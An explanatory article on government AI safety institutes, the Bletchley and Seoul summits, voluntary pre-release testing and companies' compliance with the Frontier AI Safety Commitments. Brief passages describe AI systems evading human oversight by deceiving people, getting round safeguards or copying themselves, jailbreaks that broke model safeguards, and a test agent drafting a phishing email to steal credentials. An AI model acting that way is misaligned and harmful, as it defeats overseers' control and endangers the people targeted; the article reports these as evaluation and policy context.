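# AI Safety Institutes: Their Origins, the Seoul Summit, Their Voluntary Status and Their Relation to Binding AI Law

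## What an AI safety institute is and what it can do without a statute

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan established a third in February 2024. More governments have followed, some using different names, and the first two institutes have changed their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI under either name). The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

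The first three AI safety institutes already existed when the AI Seoul Summit took place in May 2024. At the summit, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link such institutes in an international network (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). A second group of national institutes was established after the summit.

Most of these bodies have no legal power over the companies whose models they test. Companies give UK AISI their unreleased models voluntarily and can stop doing so.

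### The type as it looked in 2024

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) offers a useful definition, based on a "first wave" of British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were small government bodies centred on technical work, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers or ran all of its government's work on AI. "Advanced AI" here mostly means frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time.

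Araujo and colleagues found seven jurisdictions with something like an institute, and sorted them as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Body in 2024 | Funding reported in 2024 | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 | First wave |
| US | AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/25 | First wave |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Unclear | First wave |
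| EU | AI Office | €46.5 million for setup | Same period, distinct type |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million for setup in 2022 | Possibly similar to the first wave |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Possibly similar to the first wave |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Unclear | Possibly a new trend |

The EU AI Office differs from the others because it enforces a law. France is labelled separately because its government put innovation alongside safety. This information dates from October 2024, when Canada had announced an institute but published nothing about its work. The budgets and several of the names are now out of date.

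Even the first-wave institutes, which were described as "technical", varied widely in the technical work they did. In 2024, a government could have an AI safety institute without anyone who tested frontier models. Only the UK had published significant evaluation work. The US had detailed plans. Japan had said that its institute would do no research and development of its own, and it planned to use the other institutes' work.

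### What the institutes do

Araujo and colleagues divide the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation a part of all three. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, lists evaluation, foundational research and information exchange, but not setting standards. In Britain that was the job of the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads.

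An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, the AI Security Institute recently compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use such estimates to judge how long a dangerous capability will remain limited to a few companies.

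The institute's large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, published in the journal *Science*, are a good example of its research. They concerned a general property of such systems, whereas evaluations usually test whether a particular model is dangerous.

An institute helps with standards mostly by writing down good practice and asking others to improve it. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, NIST requested public comment on a draft from CAISSI. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so a company that ignores its guidance breaks no rule.

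Institutes cooperate with each other and with the rest of their governments. UK AISI evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and the American institute also received the results. Institutes also advise ministers and the public. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), which covers the prime minister's appearance before a parliamentary committee on 30 November, also reports UK AISI's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

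### Evaluation, safeguards and testing before release

In an early account of its methods, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) described four ways of evaluating a model:

- Automated question sets, which are broad but shallow. The institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Newer models have long since overtaken those scores, but the example shows what such a test is good for, which is spotting a trend.
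- Red-teaming, in which experts in a field spend time with a model, probing what it can do and trying to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies, which ask how much a model would help someone do harm compared with existing tools such as web search.
- Agent evaluations, in which testers give a model tools and a goal and see how far it gets. The research lab METR told one agent to steal a student's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email, then failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

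The comparison with web search matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds little danger. In the institute's first projects, models and web search often gave users about the same level of information. Unlike a search engine, a model could sometimes coach a user through a problem, but it was also frequently wrong and might leave a novice worse off.

Safeguards are measures a developer adds to make a model refuse or block harmful use. They need their own tests because a model can have a dangerous ability and still be hard to misuse, or the reverse. When the institute tested safeguards with the company Faculty AI in 2023, users broke them immediately with basic prompting. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled people could use them.

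Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. Testing at this stage is valuable because the developer can still strengthen a safeguard or delay the release. Fewer options remain after release, and for open-weight models there may be very few, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

The AI Safety Institute's evaluations do not lead to a certificate. The institute called itself a "secondary check" and wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive, that it would not designate any system as "safe", and that its feedback to developers came with no warranty of accuracy. It also kept the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and planned to publish only a selection of results. That is a sensible precaution, but it limits how well outsiders can judge the quality of the tests.

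### Four powers that a regulator has

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information from a company, enter its premises or test its product without its consent, order changes, stop a release, or impose fines or other penalties. An institute that can act only with a company's permission has none of these powers.

The answer to all four questions is no for an institute that a minister or a president's administration has created by its own decision. The UK government stated in its institute's founding paper that the institute is not a regulator, that information-sharing is voluntary, and that the institute is not responsible for release decisions.

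Three years later, the law had changed little. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Three closely match the first three powers: no mandatory incident reporting, no statutory power to access models, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. Fines have no separate entry, though the committee does find the arrangements for liability and redress inadequate.

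An institute with no legal right to test models can still test released ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the institute needs no permission to examine it, and it can use a closed model on the same terms as any customer. It needs the developer's consent only for access before release or for deeper access than customers have.

The power to stop a release matters most when the institute and the developer disagree. Suppose UK AISI concludes that a model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks, but the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. The institute can report its conclusion to the developer and to ministers, but it cannot order the developer to hold the model back. The committee says that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when public and company safety assessments differ in this way.

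### What an institute has instead

An institute's first resources are its money and staff. The UK's £100 million was a large sum for a body of this kind, and by February 2024 it had paid for about two dozen researchers. The American institute had around a dozen staff later that year. Both hired well-known researchers. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback, joined the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other as a safety method, joined the British one. Staff with this expertise can argue technical points with a developer and sometimes win.

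Access to classified knowledge is harder for others to copy. The UK government argued in the founding paper that only governments can run evaluations involving national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous, the tester has to know which details are correct and which are hard to find, and much of that is secret. This access probably also gives companies a reason to cooperate, since they cannot run such tests alone.

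Everything else depends on the companies' consent. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government has likely helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse may face tougher enforcement later. That is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. The threat's credibility also depends on the government's willingness to legislate. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the launch on 29 September the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

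Consent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the company or the institute. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). UK AISI regained access after 17 days. A delay of that length may do little damage by itself, but a foreign government had interrupted the institute's core work with a request, and the institute had no legal right to demand access.

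### Three legal positions

Whether a legislature has given a body a basis in law is a separate question from whether that body can compel anyone, though people often confuse the two. Three combinations are worth distinguishing.

UK AISI and the American institute have no statutory basis of their own. Ministers or officials created them and can rename, move or redirect them. UK AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it is now part of the Cabinet Office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the American body in November as tiny, without a permanent leader, no longer publishing its research, and with staff reporting to the White House. A statute would not have prevented all of this, but it could have fixed the body's tasks so that changing them took a vote of the legislature. The American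 institute also gets no legal powers from being inside an established agency, because that agency, NIST, has no regulatory powers.

The EU AI Office has a statutory basis and can compel compliance. Mohanty and Bharadwaj note that it serves as the EU's AI safety institute and also exercises legal powers under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

An institute can also fall between these, with a statute but no power to compel anyone. The legislature makes it permanent and lists its tasks, but companies remain free to refuse its requests. British ministers have proposed something close to this. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes a plan to put UK AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. The same government response separately promised a consultation on binding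 rules for the companies building the most powerful models. A law could make the institute permanent and the answer to all four questions would still be no. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that by November 2026 Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

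## The first institutes, November 2023 to May 2024

### From taskforce to institute

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the UK government announced in April 2023. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let the Taskforce test new models before release. In June Sunak told a London tech conference that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials had negotiated the wording but not the technical details with the companies, and a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the phrase meant.

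The government first asked for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A tester who has the weights can study a model far more deeply than one who can only chat with it. The companies refused because weights are their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would make it harder to turn down the next. The government dropped the request once it became clear that its planned tests would work through a chat interface, and officials privately conceded that they should not have asked for the weights.

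The models would run on the companies' own computers, so employees could watch the tests and, some researchers worried, adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. To check whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, a tester could ask about a harmless one that requires the same skills. TIME reports that officials came away thinking it far better to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonise them and risk losing access.

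Michelle Donelan (2023), the technology secretary, wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Sunak announced the institute on 26 October. The institute opened on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first global summit on the subject. It took over the Taskforce's research team, its advisory board and its chair, Ian Hogarth. The technology ministry kept the Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, so the people testing models were no longer also responsible for promoting them.

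In the founding paper, the UK government gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its early evaluations were to cover abilities that help people do harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the possibility that humans lose control of a system. The government's initial investment of £100 million was in the Taskforce, though many accounts give it as the institute's budget. Ministers also promised the institute priority use of publicly funded supercomputers, and they promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

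The institute hired quickly for a government body. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the ministry employed one AI researcher. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May it had more than 30 and was planning an office in San Francisco.

The government's decision not to make the institute a regulator was part of a wider policy. After the King's Speech, which sets out the government's bills for the session, MPs asked Donelan whether to expect an AI bill. In the exchange, which the UK Parliament published, Donelan said no and pointed to the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" reached at Bletchley. The policy therefore relied heavily on what the companies had agreed to.

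### What the participants agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk. A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, lists ten countries, not including China, and the European Union. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. In a progress report three months later, Hogarth gave the number of companies as nine.

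Participants agreed that tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". They planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results with countries where a model would be on sale. In its press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies.

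That describes the principle fairly, but the statement contains very little that a company could break. No company promised to hand over a particular model, or to do so by a set time before launch. The statement also doesn't cover weights, the length of a test, or what happens if testers find a problem. Hogarth later wrote that the companies had "agreed to work with governments to test their next generation models", which makes the promise sound firmer than it does in the statement.

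Governments accepted a role in testing frontier models "developed within their countries". This wording was especially awkward for Britain because most of the companies present were American. Britain could cite a separate line that preserved the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies deploy their models. But on a plain reading, the United States had the stronger claim to test most of the models that the British institute had been set up to examine.

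Seven American developers had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. These included internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts, protection of unreleased model weights, and public reporting on what their systems could and could not do. The commitments said more than the Bletchley statement about how companies should run themselves, but they did not require the outside experts to come from a government. The Bletchley statement added the idea that a state body should do some of the testing.

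### An American institute inside NIST

At Bletchley on 1 November, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American institute, a day before the British one opened. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reports that she also committed it to a formal partnership with its British counterpart. Britain has the better claim to have been first, because its institute opened with a team that had been at work for months, while the American one was still only a plan. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, took the job in February 2024. Congress funded the institute without passing a law to define its tasks. The Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* reports that the 2024 federal budget included $10 million to set it up.

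Those tasks came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025. The order gave work to the Commerce Department, and the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) presents the institute as the means of supporting that work.

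The law firm Brownstein set out the main jobs for NIST in a chart. Within 270 days, which meant by late July 2024, NIST had to write:

- a companion for generative AI to its existing guide on managing AI risks
- a similar companion to its guide on secure software development
- guidelines to help developers red-team their models, especially powerful ones with both civilian and military uses

It also had to start an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do. All of this work was guidance. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, handled that reporting. The American institute therefore began with a presidential mandate and deadlines for its own work, but developers had no obligations to it.

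Officials cited NIST's long history of developing standards as the reason for choosing it. NIST had also produced the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that was already in use and that the order required it to extend. Elham Tabassi, who had led work on the framework, became the institute's chief technology officer. NIST was used to working with industry by invitation, and the day after Raimondo's speech it called for members to join a consortium on evaluation methods. NIST (2023) described the consortium as a core element of the institute. Placing the institute at NIST was probably the quickest way to get it running without new legislation, though NIST had no regulatory powers to give it.

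### Japan and Singapore

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body under the economy ministry. In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre dated from 2022.

In a profile of Matt Clifford, who helped design the British Taskforce, TIME wrote that the United States, Singapore and Japan had emulated it. They copied the idea more than the design. Britain had hired a team of researchers into a ministry to test frontier models, while the other three gave the new role to existing institutions with different skills and relations to government. This made it easy for a country to set up an institute.

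### The first test of voluntary access

Hogarth announced on 5 February 2024 that the British institute had begun testing models before their release. Within days the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Gale's (2024) summary of that report, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, says people close to the companies pointed out that no law obliged the companies to change or delay a product. Hogarth replied on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed to government testing before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said that testing was under way and that, if the institute found risks, the government would expect the companies "to take any relevant action ahead of launching". MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want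 clearer rules for AI models* reports that Google DeepMind confirmed it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

A more serious allegation came in the spring, when Politico reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. In May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote, "If true, this would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested, the changes it had requested and any that developers had declined to make. It also asked for the names of any companies that had refused access, and their reasons. Computer Weekly asked the ministry whether the institute had tested every model the companies had agreed to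 provide, but got no response.

The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in the week of the Seoul summit, gave the institute's account of pre-deployment testing in general terms. In it, Hogarth wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" and promised to share more in due course. He also confirmed that the institute had tested a frontier model before its deployment, but didn't name it. The report gave results from tests in April, but those were on models already open to the public. Even basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) worked on them.

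Later reporting suggests that both accounts were partly right. According to TIME, the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, including at least three frontier models before their launch (Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1). Of these three, only Gemini Ultra had been released by the spring of 2024. The institute had therefore probably secured early access to at least one leading model by then, but there is no public record that it had early access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. This does not prove that any of them refused, since a company might have offered access too late to be useful or on terms the institute could not accept. The Bletchley statement gave no standard for judging such an offer.

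The committee asked the right questions, but they would have been easier to answer if the institute had been a regulator with a legal right to demand models. A company would then have either complied with a formal request or been in breach. Without that right, the institute had a reason to stay quiet even if a company was being difficult, because it could lose access to the company's next model by naming it. Later formal agreements with individual companies made the terms clearer but were still voluntary.

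### The UK-US memorandum

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a more detailed basis for the partnership announced the previous November. Such a memorandum records what two governments intend to do and normally creates no legal duties.

The institutes planned at least one joint testing exercise, in which both would run the same tests on the same publicly accessible model and compare methods and results. Because the model was public, they could start without asking a developer for early access. They were also considering staff exchanges, as Claims Journal (2024) reports. In a statement to MPs, Donelan said the aim was an "interoperable programme of work" (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). This would let each institute understand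 and reuse the other's results. Without common methods, British and American scores for the same model might differ because of the tests, and a company might have to go through similar evaluations twice.

For Britain, the partnership also eased the difficulty left by the Bletchley statement. The American institute was the natural one to test American models, and the British one had more money and staff. By sharing results, each could make up for some of what the other lacked. However, the memorandum gave neither institute new power over the companies, so they could share only what developers had let them find out.

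Donelan called it "the first agreement of its kind anywhere in the world", and both governments said they were working on similar partnerships with other countries. Britain announced one with Canada in May, which also provided for sharing expertise and exchanging staff. By then the British institute wanted more than two-country agreements, and in the same progress report Hogarth proposed a network of institutes and equivalent bodies. The network would divide up the work on testing, standards and research, and make it simpler for companies to deal with several governments at once.

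## What was agreed at the Seoul Summit in May 2024

Governments took up the idea of a network at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Seoul Summit*, called it a "mini summit" and noted that attendance was down from Bletchley. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of national leaders on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second.

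The states at the Seoul Summit adopted three texts, which the Australian Government (2024) lists in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*. Sixteen AI companies made a separate set of promises in a fourth text. None of the four is legally binding.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Cooperation on safe, innovative and inclusive AI, and support for AI safety institutes |
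| Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science (annex to the declaration) | 21 May | The same ten countries and the EU | Cooperation between institutes and, in time, a network |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | Sixteen companies | Risk thresholds, published safety frameworks, and no development or release of models that cannot be kept below the thresholds |
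| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Work on defining severe risks, and common guidelines for testing |

### The Seoul Declaration

The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published. The first summit, at Bletchley, had been about safety alone, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made it unusual.

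Most of the declaration is general, but one paragraph concerns the institutes. The leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions, "including supervisory bodies". This wording is broad enough to cover both a regulator such as the EU AI Office and a research centre with no legal powers. In another paragraph they "note" the companies' commitments, which is weaker than endorsing them or offering to enforce them.

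### What the Statement of Intent asks of its signatories

The network comes from the annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published with the declaration. In it, the leaders said they would take steps towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, including by "endeavouring to promote complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods and overall approaches.

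They did not define complementarity or interoperability. In its ordinary sense, complementarity means that the institutes' work fits together: one might specialise in biological risks while another tests how models behave in languages other than English. Interoperability, the ability to use each other's results, was already an aim of the British-American partnership. If two institutes measure how well the same model can hack into a computer, one might give it a single attempt while the other gives it ten attempts and a set of hacking tools. The second institute will probably report a much higher score. Unless the two agree on such settings, or at least record them in the same way, neither can rely on the other's results. They don't need the same laws to do this, which mattered because the group included both regulators and bodies with no powers. Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected interoperability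 despite such differences to be a key measure of the network's success.

The statement also has a list of what cooperation "may include":

- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
- exchanging evaluations, or creating them together, along with the data sets and criteria they need
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- setting up shared technical resources
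- promoting good security practices in research

The leaders qualified the first item with "as appropriate" and the second with "where appropriate". The caution is reasonable because much of what an institute knows about an unreleased model comes from the developer in confidence. But the wording also lets each government decide what to share.

A government could have signed the statement and then ignored it without breaking any legal duty. States that want to bind themselves usually write that they "shall" do something, but the word does not appear in the statement. The leaders instead use verbs such as "affirm", "commend", "acknowledge" and "recognise". They express a "shared intent to take steps", say they "intend to coordinate", and describe a "shared ambition to develop" a network among key partners. They set no deadline or budget, and no procedure for dealing with a member that does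 nothing.

Signing the Seoul statement did not oblige a government to found an institute. The leaders commended work already under way to create or expand "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the founding members that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed at its launch in San Francisco that November. Kenya was a founding member, although it had not signed.

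Accounts from the time often made the agreement sound firmer than its text. The UK government wrote in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* that the agreement had "committed nations" to launching the network, and that their cooperation "will include" sharing information about models. Jackson (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit* that the institutes "will have to demonstrate their progress" in testing by the next summit. The leaders did intend to "report progress", but none of the Seoul texts gives the institutes such a deadline.

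### Who did not sign

China was the most obvious absence, as LBC noted on the first day in *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests* (2024). It had signed the general declaration at Bletchley six months earlier. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes China as refraining from signing the Seoul Declaration, which implies that the choice was China's alone, but according to CSIS the organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting. China attended that meeting in person and took part in the discussions, but did not sign the ministers' statement either. It did sign the declaration at the following summit, in Paris.

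India signed the ministerial statement but neither the Seoul Declaration nor the Statement of Intent. Mohanty and Bharadwaj took its signature as a sign of political interest in an Indian institute. The United Arab Emirates also signed only the ministerial statement of the three, although two of the sixteen companies that made commitments at Seoul are based there. The network therefore began as a plan among close partners of the United States and Britain. This probably made it easier to discuss sensitive test results, but it left out China, which has the most advanced AI industry after the United States.

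### The ministers' statement

The ten countries and the EU supported the second day's text, along with Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. An AI system could give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds at which such risks would be severe without measures against them, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before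 the next summit, in France.

These thresholds differ from those in the companies' commitments. Donelan said in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release, that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set the level at which a risk becomes severe. In principle, a government could use the countries' threshold to judge whether a company had set its own too high. The ministers did not say what would happen if it had.

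The ministers also affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes in international cooperation. They planned to share good practice and evaluation data sets through their institutes "or other relevant institutions", and to write safety testing guidelines together. They said test methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and acknowledged that their countries had "different domestic capacities". Few of the 27 countries had anyone who could test a frontier model.

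### What the companies promised

Nine of the sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The commitments reached further than the Statement of Intent in one respect, because they included a Chinese developer.

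AGORA's collection of AI policy documents includes an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The central idea of the commitments is the risk threshold, the point at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company was to set this threshold in advance, then check whether its models had reached it and how close they were. If a model reached the threshold, the company would continue developing or deploying it only if it judged that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

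Each company also promised to publish all this in a safety framework before the summit in France. *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the idea to documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Anthropic published the earliest of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

Anthropic later gave an example of how a company can act on a threshold without first proving that its model is dangerous. In May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the company's thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic released the model with stronger protection against jailbreaks and the theft of its weights.

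But at each step the company makes the decision. It chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments have a limited part, mostly as advisers:

- Companies "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by their home governments.
- They should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate.
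- They should share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including home governments or a body those governments appoint.
- They should explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks, "if at all".

The commitments do not mention AI safety institutes by name, although according to the British press release on the network, companies would take input from them. A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, so for the nine American companies it was the US government. None of the sixteen companies had its headquarters in Britain, though Google DeepMind is in London. As at Bletchley, the wording gave the British institute no special role unless companies chose to treat it as a trusted actor or their home governments chose to involve it.

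Some supporters thought the commitments were only a start. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a UK government release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Jackson quotes a more critical view from Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called it "problematic" for companies to decide what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it, and wanted regulation with "some teeth".

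The dispute over pre-release access that spring gave this view some support. It involved three of the four major developers that had promised such access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

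### How far the companies have complied

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). A few days earlier, the UK government updated its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to add more signatories. There were now twenty, with 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joining the original sixteen.

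The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment by the deadline, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among the ten. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

By May 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Zhang and colleagues give the same figure for December 2025, as does Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, for September 2026. Eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not kept their simplest promise, to publish a framework, more than a year and a half after the deadline.

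According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the twelve signatories that have published frameworks are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu have not published one. IBM has summarised its existing practices but has no framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published one only for AI that runs on devices. These last eight include all three Chinese signatories, as well as companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The record is better among the companies that matter most for frontier risk, since all the leading American developers have published.

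It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than to tell whether the framework would ever stop a release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding for a young field. The scores are also for documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

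The companies agreed at Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions attached. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing development, the central Seoul commitment. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

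The companies had also promised to explain publicly any changes to their approaches and give their reasons. To test how well they kept this promise, Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. Weakened commitments were more likely to go unmentioned than strengthened ones. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages may be off, but the direction is fairly clear. Practice varied a lot between companies. Anthropic published marked-up copies of its more recent revisions, while xAI gave no account of its changes.

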